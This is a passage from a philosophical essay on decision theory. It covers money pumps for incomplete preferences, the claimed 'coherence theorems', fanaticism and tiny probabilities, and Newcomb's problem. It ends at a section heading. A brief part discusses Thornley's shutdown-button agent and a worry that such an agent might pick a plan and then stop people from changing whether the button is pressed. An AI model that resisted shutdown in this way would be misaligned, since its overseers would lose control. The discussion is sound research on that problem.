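Suppose she has a contract for a law job at $100,000 (A). A recruiter will offer to swap it for the philosophy job (B). If she accepts, he will offer to swap that for the law job at $99,000 (A−). She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either law job. She therefore has no objection to either swap, and if she makes both, she gives up $1,000 for nothing.

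Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it. She could keep A, or take B and refuse the second swap, without choosing something she likes less. The academic with cyclic preferences was worse off, because she preferred what the dean offered at each step. The recruiter's scheme is also unreliable, since he may only exchange the philosophy job for the legal one. And it would work equally well on someone who was indifferent between philosophy and both legal jobs, so it doesn't help us decide whether to give up completeness or transitivity.

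Gustafsson argues that an agent with this gap should nevertheless refuse the first swap. He starts from the claim that knowingly making both swaps would be irrational. He thinks that if a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences aren't, at least one of the choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then A is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A−, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so swapping A for B is irrational even if she then keeps B.

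This gives him a rule of precaution. An agent should take what she can have now if continuing could leave her with something worse and couldn't get her anything she prefers. An agent who follows this rule keeps A, so the recruiter's two offers can't leave her worse off.

### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson then uses the rule of precaution to exploit her. She again starts with law at $100,000, and the recruiter makes up to four offers. The series ends as soon as she accepts one:

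| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | law at $99,000 | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | law at $98,000 | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | philosophy at $70,000 | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | philosophy at $69,000 | she keeps law at $100,000 |

She prefers more money in the same career, but has no preference between any of these legal jobs and either philosophy job. She reasons backwards:

- At offer 4, she might rationally accept or refuse.
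- At offer 3, refusing might leave her with philosophy at $69,000, which is worse than philosophy at $70,000, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to that job. By the rule of precaution, she accepts.
- At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between law at $98,000 and philosophy at $70,000, and might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave her with law at $98,000, which is worse than law at $99,000, and it can't lead to anything she prefers. By the same rule, she accepts.

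She has paid $1,000 for a legal career she already had. Gustafsson assumes that if two options remain incomparable when one is made slightly worse, they also remain incomparable when the other is made slightly worse. This seems reasonable for the two careers. As with the Upfront Money Pump, he doesn't need to assume that she would remain rational after an irrational choice.

The rule of precaution is the doubtful premise. She could refuse all four offers and keep law at $100,000 without ever choosing something she liked less. She accepts the first offer only to protect herself from a later choice that is entirely up to her. If she is certain that she would never take law at $98,000, the protection seems pointless.

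Gustafsson, who published a further, behavioural money-pump argument for completeness in 2025, replies that his case for the rule assumes nothing about what she expects to do. But it does assume decision-tree separability, which implies that her earlier choices can't affect what it is rational for her to choose now. If her earlier refusals can make it wrong to take law at $98,000, we can fault that choice rather than her decision to go on.

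### Remembering what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If she swaps law at $100,000 for philosophy, she will then refuse law at $99,000. If the recruiter makes his four offers, she can refuse law at $99,000 and will then refuse law at $98,000 too. She will end up with philosophy at $70,000 or law at $100,000, depending on whether she accepts the third offer, without paying anything.

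The policy never requires her to choose against her preferences, provided she knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she gave up A to get a choice between B and C. The policy could make her choose against her preferences only if B were worse than A, so that she had to choose C, and she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

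This differs importantly from the case of the resolute academic, who had to turn down a job she preferred. Gustafsson asked why anyone would keep to a plan in that situation. A woman who keeps philosophy instead of switching to law at $99,000 can answer that she doesn't prefer the legal job, so she has no reason to abandon her policy. Gustafsson can still say that the job she gave up is a sunk cost and that switching now wouldn't be a mistake. But even if he is right, she can reliably choose not to switch. His argument then shows at most that her first swap was irrational because of something she could have done later but was never going to do. That claim is much harder to believe than the claim that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept.

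In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves a more general result about a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent identifies the acceptable plans among those still open to her, and follows any that wasn't worse than another of them earlier on. The result is that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when she is uncertain about events. The proof requires only that she has no cycles of preference and indifference that include a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

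### Does the policy fill in the gaps?

John Wentworth once argued that an agent could have incomplete preferences without any disadvantage. His example was an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, which claims that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.

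Thornley's policy prevents this in the examples so far, but critics reply that it gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the woman has turned down law at $100,000, she will always choose philosophy over law at $99,000, as if she preferred it. If she keeps turning options down, her choices may eventually look like those of someone who can compare every pair. This happens only when, for every pair of options she can't compare, she has turned down something better than one of them. That could take a very long time or never happen.

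Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it does choose. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat. But it could equally well have set off towards the water, so its choice doesn't show that it preferred the hay.

The case is harder when options appear that the agent hadn't foreseen. Suppose her options fall into groups, and she can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Petersen proves that she will always have at least as many options to choose between arbitrarily as there are groups. However many legal and philosophy jobs the woman turns down, she can still choose either the best legal job or the best philosophy job. The proof requires transitive preferences and leaves out chance events.

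A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the rule merely completes the agent's preferences at the start. The agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts like someone whose complete preferences favour that plan. This seems right as a prediction of what she will do after choosing. But it doesn't show that she was required to have complete preferences, because she could have picked a different plan without making a mistake.

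Another objection is that an agent who might receive many different offers, depending on chance, must settle all her preferences in advance to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley answers that she can plan for each possible offer and predict what she would do if she received it. If she misjudges which offers are likely, she may still end up with less than she could have had, but so may someone with complete preferences.

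### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. They add that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't choose such strategies, and conclude that these agents will maximise expected utility. Thornley claims that no such theorem exists. He goes through the results that people usually cite:

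- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms about preferences and don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. They restrict her beliefs, and her preferences could still be incomplete. Cox's theorem is also only about degrees of belief.
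- The complete class theorem proves that a way of choosing acts in response to evidence is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out none of the possible circumstances. This does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the beginning.

In 2007, Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the need to avoid exploitation, but Thornley says Omohundro overlooked completeness. Gustafsson's arguments do cover completeness, but they aren't theorems about dominated strategies, since they depend on disputable premises such as separability. Hammond's theorem doesn't rule out gaps in an agent's preferences either, because it treats them as indifference.

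Thornley seems right about all these results. His list can't rule out a theorem that nobody has thought of yet, but Petersen's result comes closer to doing so. If some agents with gaps never choose a dominated strategy, no theorem can prove that all such agents are liable to choose one.

The argument about artificial agents also has to support a different conclusion from Gustafsson's. He argues that rationality requires complete preferences, and his argument doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet the recruiter. Someone who predicts that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences needs to know what situations they will face, how people will build them, and whether they could follow a policy like Thornley's. Even if that policy were irrational, an agent that followed it wouldn't lose anything to the recruiter, so the threat of exploitation would give it no reason to complete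 its preferences.

People might also want to build agents with preferential gaps. Petersen's article responds to Thornley's proposal to use these gaps to design an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. The commenter who thought Petersen's rule completes preferences at the start worried that such an agent would pick a plan in which the button is pressed, or one in which it isn't, and then stop people from changing the outcome. This is a serious worry for that design, but it doesn't affect whether gaps are rational.

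### Taking the better envelope

Gaps cause different problems when the agent doesn't know what she will get. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle called opaque sweetening. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains a contract for law at $99,000 and which contains one for philosophy at $69,000. Someone then adds $1,000 to whichever salary is in the left envelope:

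| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | law at $100,000 | philosophy at $70,000 |
| Right envelope | philosophy at $69,000 | law at $99,000 |

Each envelope gives the woman an even chance of each career, and the left one pays $1,000 more in either career, so it seems obvious that she should take the left one. But she knows that however the coin landed, she wouldn't prefer the contract in the left envelope if she opened both.

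The Never Worse Principle supports the second line of thought. It holds that if one option never does worse than another, the agent shouldn't prefer the other. The right envelope never contains a contract she likes less than the one in the left, so she shouldn't prefer the left. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle.

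A third envelope shows the conflict. It contains philosophy at $70,000 if the coin lands heads and law at $100,000 if it lands tails. It gives her the same chances of the same contracts as the left envelope, so if she cares only about those chances, she is indifferent between the two envelopes. It is better than the right envelope whichever way the coin lands, since it offers the same career with $1,000 more. By transitivity, she should prefer the left envelope to the right one, which the Never Worse Principle forbids.

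Doody accepts that agents with gaps are already vulnerable to money pumps, but thinks the money-pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. If so, the agent choosing between the envelopes should give up the Never Worse Principle and take the left one. This seems right, because the principle compares the envelopes one coin result at a time, which leaves out that the left one improves her chances in both careers.

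### Apples and oranges

Lederman defends a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, which avoids this problem. Under this principle, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. She can therefore prefer the left envelope, because it might contain law at $100,000 and the right one might contain law at $99,000. But Negative Dominance still conflicts with independence.

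Suppose that a shopper likes both apples and oranges but can't always say how many of one are worth how many of the other. She doesn't prefer gaining 4 apples and losing 2 oranges to making no trade, and she doesn't prefer losing 2 apples and gaining 4 oranges to making no trade. Negative Dominance implies that she shouldn't prefer a coin toss between these two trades to making no trade. But if she values each extra apple equally, values each extra orange equally and isn't averse to risk, independence implies that she should:

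1. She is indifferent between no trade and an even chance of gaining or losing 4 apples, and the same is true of oranges. By independence, she is also indifferent between no trade and a lottery with four equally likely outcomes: gaining 4 apples, losing 4 apples, gaining 4 oranges and losing 4 oranges.
2. Now add 4 oranges to the outcome where she loses 4 apples, and 4 apples to the outcome where she loses 4 oranges. By independence, this improves the lottery, so she prefers it to no trade.
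3. In two of the four outcomes she now gains 4 oranges, and in one of those two she also loses 4 apples. Together, they are as good to her as gaining 4 oranges and losing 2 apples for certain. Similarly, the other two are as good as gaining 4 apples and losing 2 oranges.
4. By independence again, the whole lottery is as good as a coin toss between the two trades. So she prefers the coin toss to no trade.

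Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if she is averse to risk or values each extra apple less than the one before. He responds by rejecting independence, and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence is consistent.

Anyone who represents the shopper with a set of expected utilities has to reject Negative Dominance instead. Suppose that one function in the set counts an orange as worth three apples and the other counts an apple as worth three oranges:

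| | Apples + 3 × oranges | 3 × apples + oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 apples, lose 2 oranges | −2 | 10 |
| Lose 2 apples, gain 4 oranges | 10 | −2 |
| Coin toss between the two trades | 4 | 4 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 |

The functions differ on whether each trade is better than no trade, but both rank the coin toss above no trade. This seems a good reason to accept the toss before it happens. Lederman objects that the shopper will go home with the result of only one trade, and she prefers neither trade to what she has. Defenders of independence reasoned similarly about the tickets in the Allais choices, but in the shopper's case this reasoning counts against independence.

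Gustafsson's money pump can't settle this dispute, because he assumes complete preferences when he argues for independence. An agent with complete preferences can satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance, which gives completeness some support that doesn't depend on an exploiter or a rule of precaution. The support is limited, because someone who finds incomplete preferences reasonable can give up either principle, and the shopper's coin toss is a fairly good reason to give up Negative Dominance.

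## Unbounded values and very small probabilities

Maximising expected utility can fail to guide an agent even if they can compare every pair of options and satisfy independence. Some gambles have infinite expected utility, and for others it is undefined. Even when expected utility is finite, maximising it may require choosing a gamble that will almost certainly fail over something good that the agent could have had for sure.

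### The St Petersburg and Pasadena games

The St Petersburg game goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She gets $2 if the first toss lands heads, $4 if the first heads comes on the second toss, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays $2ⁿ, so the expected payment is

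½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, although the player has only a 1 in 32 chance of winning more than $32.

The answer can be more sensible if each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer. Suppose her utility rises by 1 whenever her winnings double, so $2 has a utility of 1, $4 has a utility of 2 and $8 has a utility of 3. The game then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2, so it is exactly as good as $4. But if the prizes are instead $4, $16, $256 and so on, their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum is infinite again. Prizes can be chosen to make the sum infinite for anyone whose utilities have no upper limit.

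An infinite price wouldn't be right either. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, consider Lin, who values every dollar equally. A shortened game that pays nothing after the nth toss is worth n dollars to her, and the full game is better than every shortened one, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But the full game is sure to pay only a finite sum, so if Lin has something better than every finite sum, such as true love, she shouldn't give it up for the game. No sure thing, then, is worth exactly as much to her as the game.

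The Pasadena game, invented by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, has no expected value, finite or infinite. It uses the same coin, but the player wins $2ⁿ/n if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss and loses that amount if it comes on an even-numbered one. Multiplying each payment by its probability gives

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

In this order the sum approaches 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, 1 + ⅓ − ½ + ⅕ + ⅐ − ¼ + …, it approaches 1.04. We can reach any total by choosing a suitable order, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. Nothing in the game determines which order to use.

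The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands. It is obviously better, but expected utility theory can't rank it higher because neither game has an expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mark Colyvan's proposal to take the difference in value between two options in each possible case, weight it by the probability of that case, and add up the results. The difference here is always a dollar in Altadena's favor, so Altadena ranks higher. This is a good way to compare the two games, but it can't be used to work out how much to pay for either.

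### Continuity and lexical priorities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover these games, because its lotteries have finitely many outcomes. But it does exclude infinitely valuable outcomes, because its continuity axiom requires that, for any three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Russell and Isaacs describe someone who violates only this condition. Maggie likes the aquarium best, then the park, then staying at home. She compares lotteries by their chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which has the higher chance of the aquarium or, if they tie on that, which has the higher chance of the park. But she prefers a lottery between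 the aquarium and home to a certain trip to the park if the lottery gives any chance of the aquarium, and prefers the park if it gives none, so no probability makes her indifferent between them.

No single real-valued function represents lexical priorities like Maggie's, but they don't seem irrational. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for the other axioms, but only an almost-money-pump argument for continuity. A real money pump is hard to find because it would have to make Maggie pay for something she could have kept for free. She would swap a certain trip to the park for a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium and almost certainly end up at home, but she would have given up the trip for a chance she wanted. Most people seem to satisfy continuity, since they will drive across town for a small treat despite the slight risk of a fatal crash. This is a reason to assume continuity when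 modelling them, but not to require it of an ideal agent.

### A thousand trades with the devil

Tiny chances cause trouble even if no outcome is infinitely good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil keeps offering to swap her ticket for one that gives many more years but is slightly less likely to work. Suppose that each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the chance by 0.99:

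| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9801 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000043 |

Each trade looks excellent, but after a thousand of them her ticket has about one chance in 23,000 of working, so she will almost certainly die that night. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, each trade lowers the chance by only 0.1 per cent, and 50,000 trades leave her with less than one chance in 10²¹.

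They prove that any theory of how to value prospects must have at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure thing, however good, and any chance, however small, there is some finite prize that would make the chance better than the sure thing.
- **Timidity:** it is sometimes permissible to refuse a tiny reduction in the chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- **Intransitivity:** each ticket may be better than the one before, although the last isn't better than the first.

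Someone who takes the third option and prefers the first ticket to the last has cyclic preferences, so she is vulnerable to money pumps. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it is reasonable to become more confident in giving it up after seeing the problems with the other options.

An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if her utilities have no upper limit and timid if they do. She prefers a one-in-a-million chance of a prize to a sure thing if the prize is more than a million times as good, and without an upper limit there is always such a prize. Risk weighting doesn't change this. Under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the prize has to be more than a trillion times as good, but such a prize still exists.

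### The price of recklessness

Philosophers also call this attitude to tiny chances fanaticism. It seems absurd, but our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. Russell and Isaacs mention an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than 2,000.

The consequences of recklessness are harder to dismiss. If a tiny chance of a vast but finite prize is better than any given sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize should be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is nearly certain that nobody can create infinite value. It could build a utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to create infinite value. If its members were reckless, they would probably keep looking as long as they had the slightest doubt that it was impossible.

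A reckless agent can also lose money for nothing. Suppose Lin has a ticket for the St Petersburg game, and a stranger offers her $100 and a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for it. She pays $50 for a taxi to meet him. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home. She would have done the same whatever finite sum his ticket had won.

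Foresight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that she knows the stranger will come to her, tell her what her ticket has won, and offer to swap tickets if she pays $100. She also knows that she would accept the swap no matter what she had won. Beforehand, she considers paying $100 and swapping tickets worse than paying $50 and keeping her own, so she would pay $50 to cancel the meeting, even though she could meet him and refuse the swap.

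Lin violates an infinite version of the sure-thing principle. This version says that if someone would prefer one option whatever the answer to a question turned out to be, she should prefer it now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that money pumps and the value of free information support this principle about as well as they support the finite one. They prove that an agent with complete and transitive preferences satisfies the corresponding version of independence if and only if she satisfies ordinary independence and there is no endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good to her as the one before. Maggie meets both conditions, but Lin doesn't. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that complete and transitive preferences that meet both conditions can always be represented by sequences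 of bounded utilities that the agent compares in lexical order.

This is awkward for people who use money pumps to defend expected utility but want to count every life saved equally, without limit. Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to conclude. They find nothing wrong with Methuselah, who would pay a dollar for any chance, however small, of living longer, if the extra life were long enough. Yet his preferences lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

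### Bounded utility

The simplest way to avoid recklessness is to put a limit on utility. Suppose that the dying woman gives n extra years a utility of n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Her first five trades then look like this:

| Trades | Years | Chance | Utility if the ticket works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9900 | 0.0909 | 0.0900 |
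| 2 | 100 | 0.9801 | 0.5000 | 0.4900 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9703 | 0.9091 | 0.8821 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9606 | 0.9901 | 0.9511 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9510 | 0.9990 | 0.9500 |

She stops after four trades with a 96 per cent chance of another 10,000 years, which seems sensible. But she would refuse the fifth trade however many years the devil offered, because even a prize with a utility of 1 would give her an expected utility of only 0.9510.

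A limit may be reasonable for years of one's own life, but it is less plausible for other people's lives, since the millionth person saved has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas add that if there is a limit on the total value of the world, the importance of ending extreme poverty here could depend on how many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Even with a limit, a long shot can still be the better choice. If history has gone so well that the world is already near the limit, it may be better to help a few people in the unlikely case that historians have hidden terrible suffering than to help everyone in the likely case that they haven't.

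Someone who finds a limit on utility plausible may still not be certain of it. If she takes a weighted average of the utility functions she considers possible, and any of them is unbounded, the average is normally unbounded too. She then becomes reckless, however little weight she gives the unbounded one. She could avoid this by following only the utility function she finds most likely, but then she isn't treating uncertainty about value as expected utility theory treats other uncertainty.

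### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. The simplest version fails because every outcome has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail. For example, a ticket offering a 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, and an agent who ignored all of them would see no value in the ticket.

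Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a prospect, except to break ties. Suppose the dying woman ignores the best outcomes if their combined chance is below 1 in 10,000. She refuses the devil's 917th trade, because it would take her below this threshold. But by then she has accepted 916 trades, and her ticket has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. A higher threshold would stop her sooner, but she would then ignore risks that most people take seriously. Wherever she sets the threshold, she will prefer a chance just above it of saving one life to a chance just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. This seems worse than bounded utility, which at least makes her attitude change gradually.

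### Falling back on stochastic dominance

A less demanding rule is to reject only options that are stochastically dominated. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. This rule correctly favours the Altadena game over the Pasadena game without needing an expected value for either. But it seems too weak, since it permits someone to choose a guaranteed £1 over a 99 per cent chance of £1 million.

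Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that the rule becomes much stronger when an agent is uncertain enough about value that her choice doesn't affect. Suppose that she can have one unit of value for certain or an even chance of three. Neither option dominates the other, because the first is more likely to give her at least one unit and the second is more likely to give her at least three. But now suppose that she cares about the total value in the world, and that the background amount is a whole number of units, positive or negative. Zero is the most likely amount, and each further unit in either direction is 10 per cent less likely than the one before. Her chances of reaching various totals are:

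| Total value | With the certain unit | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least −10 | 85% | 86% |
| At least 0 | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 | 20% | 22% |

The gamble also gives her a better chance of reaching any other total, so it dominates, and she must choose the option with the higher expected value.

Long shots remain optional. In this example, the certain unit makes her 10 per cent less likely to fall short of any very low total. A gamble with less than a 10 per cent chance of paying out can't reduce that risk as much, however large the prize, so it never dominates the certain unit. More background uncertainty would lower this threshold but not remove it. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that this kind of uncertainty looks unavoidable for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. Someone who cares only about a small and predictable part of it gets much less guidance.

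Tarsney's proposal seems the most promising of the three repairs, because it explains why expected value is a good guide to ordinary risks without requiring anyone to risk everything on a tiny chance. It is still timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, since it permits the dying woman to refuse some of the devil's trades, but doesn't require her to. Accepting it means giving up the claim that maximising expected utility is a fundamental requirement.

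Stochastic dominance also has surprising consequences when prospects have infinitely many outcomes. *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) gives an example. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, then presses a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has arranged that if the button is blue, 2ⁿ people will come into existence there, where n is the number of tosses. You must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. All of these people would have equally good lives.

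Suppose you must choose between red and blue, and your choice makes no difference to any possible person's chance of existing. If you choose red, there will be two new people with probability ½, four with probability ¼, eight with probability ⅛, and so on. Blue offers the same prospect, except that it gives a ½ probability of no new people instead of two, so red is better. Goodsell uses cases like this to prove that stochastic dominance, together with some weak assumptions, conflicts with the principle that two prospects are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances.

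If Saturn's representative had done nothing, the two buttons would have been equally good. So what happens on Saturn can affect what you should do on Jupiter, even though you can't influence Saturn. This weakens the objection that bounded utility makes our choices depend on remote galaxies, though Beckstead and Thomas could reply that our choices depend on such things far more if value has a limit. Goodsell still tries, in *Decision theory unbound* (2024), to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

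## Does ideal rationality require one of the standard decision theories?

The standard decision theories are usually listed as von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, but only the last two are rivals. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions constrain an agent's preferences among prospects whose probabilities she already knows. Evidential and causal decision theory specify which probabilities she should attach to the outcomes of an act, and so which prospect she gets by choosing it. She can therefore combine von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions with either theory.

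### Evidence and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides that studying is pointless because he doesn't need to study if he is going to pass, and studying is wasted effort if he is going to fail. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose passing has a utility of 10, the effort of studying lowers his utility by 2, and his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

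The probability of passing "if he studies" can mean two things. In evidential decision theory, which comes from Richard Jeffrey, it is the conditional probability P(pass | study), the probability that he passes and studies divided by the probability that he studies. If A is an act and S₁, …, Sₙ are the states the world might be in, the act's value is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × u(A and Sₙ)

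This measures how good it would be for the agent to learn that she was going to do A.

But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, it is more likely to land heads next time, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Causal decision theory therefore uses the probability that a state *would* hold if the agent did A, which we can write as P(A → S). Robert Stalnaker suggested this in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. The formula is otherwise the same:

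U(A) = P(A → S₁) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(A → Sₙ) × u(A and Sₙ)

When she works out what would happen if she did A, she holds fixed everything her act can't influence, including the past. The two formulas agree for the student, because the only reason studying is evidence that he will pass is that it helps him pass.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case in which the standard decision theories disagree. He named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A woman can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Someone has already predicted her choice. He put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise he left it empty.

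| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and that she values every dollar equally. The evidential values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

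So under evidential theory, she should take one box, and this would hold even if the predictor were right only 50.1 per cent of the time.

Her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so causal theory uses the same probability of the million for both acts. If we call it q, the causal values are:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

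Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever q is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't favour either answer. They require her to prefer a 99 per cent chance of $1 million to a 1 per cent chance of slightly more, but they don't determine whether she is choosing between those prospects.

Savage's theory, which multiplies utilities by the unconditional probabilities of states, can give either answer, depending on how the states are described. If the states are the two possible predictions, she should take both boxes. If they are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, she should take one. Lewis's version of causal theory avoids this by requiring each state to specify how the things she cares about depend on her acts. "The prediction is right" doesn't qualify, because whether a given prediction is right depends on how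 many boxes she takes.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Someone who takes one box and finds a million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both, and someone who takes both and finds only $1,000 would have had nothing by taking one. This is a good reply to the claim that people who take both boxes gave up a million dollars, since the million was never there for them to take.

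*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a different argument for evidential decision theory. An act's evidential value is its desirability, measured the way Jeffrey measures the desirability of any event. Causal theorists therefore have to say that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one. They can accept this by distinguishing acts that would be good news from acts that would do some good.

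An evidential agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose a friend offers to open the opaque box before she chooses. Once she has seen what is in it, she will take both boxes, because her choice is no longer evidence of its contents. If the predictor is just as good at predicting people who look, looking has an evidential value of $11,000 and not looking has a value of $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. Buchak's agent also avoids free information, and doing so seems no less odd here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

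Causal theorists can agree that it is good to be disposed to take one box, because forming that disposition before the prediction would cause the predictor to put a million dollars in the box. They deny only that this makes it rational to leave $1,000 behind after the prediction. The disagreement resembles the one about resolute choice, where an agent gains by making a plan but then has to act against her preferences to keep it.

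### A gene and a bar of chocolate

Newcomb's problem is hard to use as a test because people disagree about the answer. Evidential theory does worse in medical versions of it, where a single cause produces both an attractive habit and an illness. Imagine a gene that makes people ill and also makes them more likely to eat chocolate, which is harmless. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who eat chocolate have the gene and 20 per cent of people who don't eat it have the gene, and that everyone with the gene becomes ill. A woman gives eating chocolate a utility of 1 and the illness a utility of −100. The evidential values are:

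- Eating chocolate: 1 − 0.8 × 100 = −79
- Not eating it: −0.2 × 100 = −20

It seems absurd for her to give up chocolate for this reason. She either has the gene or doesn't, and in both cases she would be better off eating it. Causal theory gives this answer because it uses the same probability of illness for both acts.

Ellery Eells defended evidential theory with the tickle defence. The gene presumably affects what people eat by giving them a craving, and the woman can notice whether she has one. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the craving have the gene, whether or not they give in to it. Once she knows that she has the craving, she learns nothing more about her genes by eating chocolate. Eating it then has a value of 1 − 80 = −79, while abstaining has a value of −80, so she should eat it.

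This works only if she knows enough about herself. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their desires, or don't act on them. Paul Horwich added that someone might know her desires but not how they lead to her choice, so that the choice gives her new evidence. Eells answered with a version in which the agent keeps learning about herself as she deliberates, but Jordan Howard Sobel argued that even this doesn't always make the two theories agree. Even an ideal agent may be unable to observe all the causes of her choices. Adding perfect self-knowledge to the ideal makes the defence much stronger, but leaves us with no evidential advice for agents who lack it.

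Eells also used the defence to argue that evidential theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's beliefs and desires explain both her choice and the prediction. Anyone who wants to take one box and still eat the chocolate has to say that the predictor knows something about the agent that she doesn't.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a more direct repair. When an act is evidence for something it doesn't influence, the agent should pretend that this thing is equally likely whatever she does. If she gives the gene a probability of one half either way, eating chocolate is better by 1. The repair gives the right answer, but she has to know what her act influences before she can apply it, so she is already using the causal idea.

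### Death in Damascus

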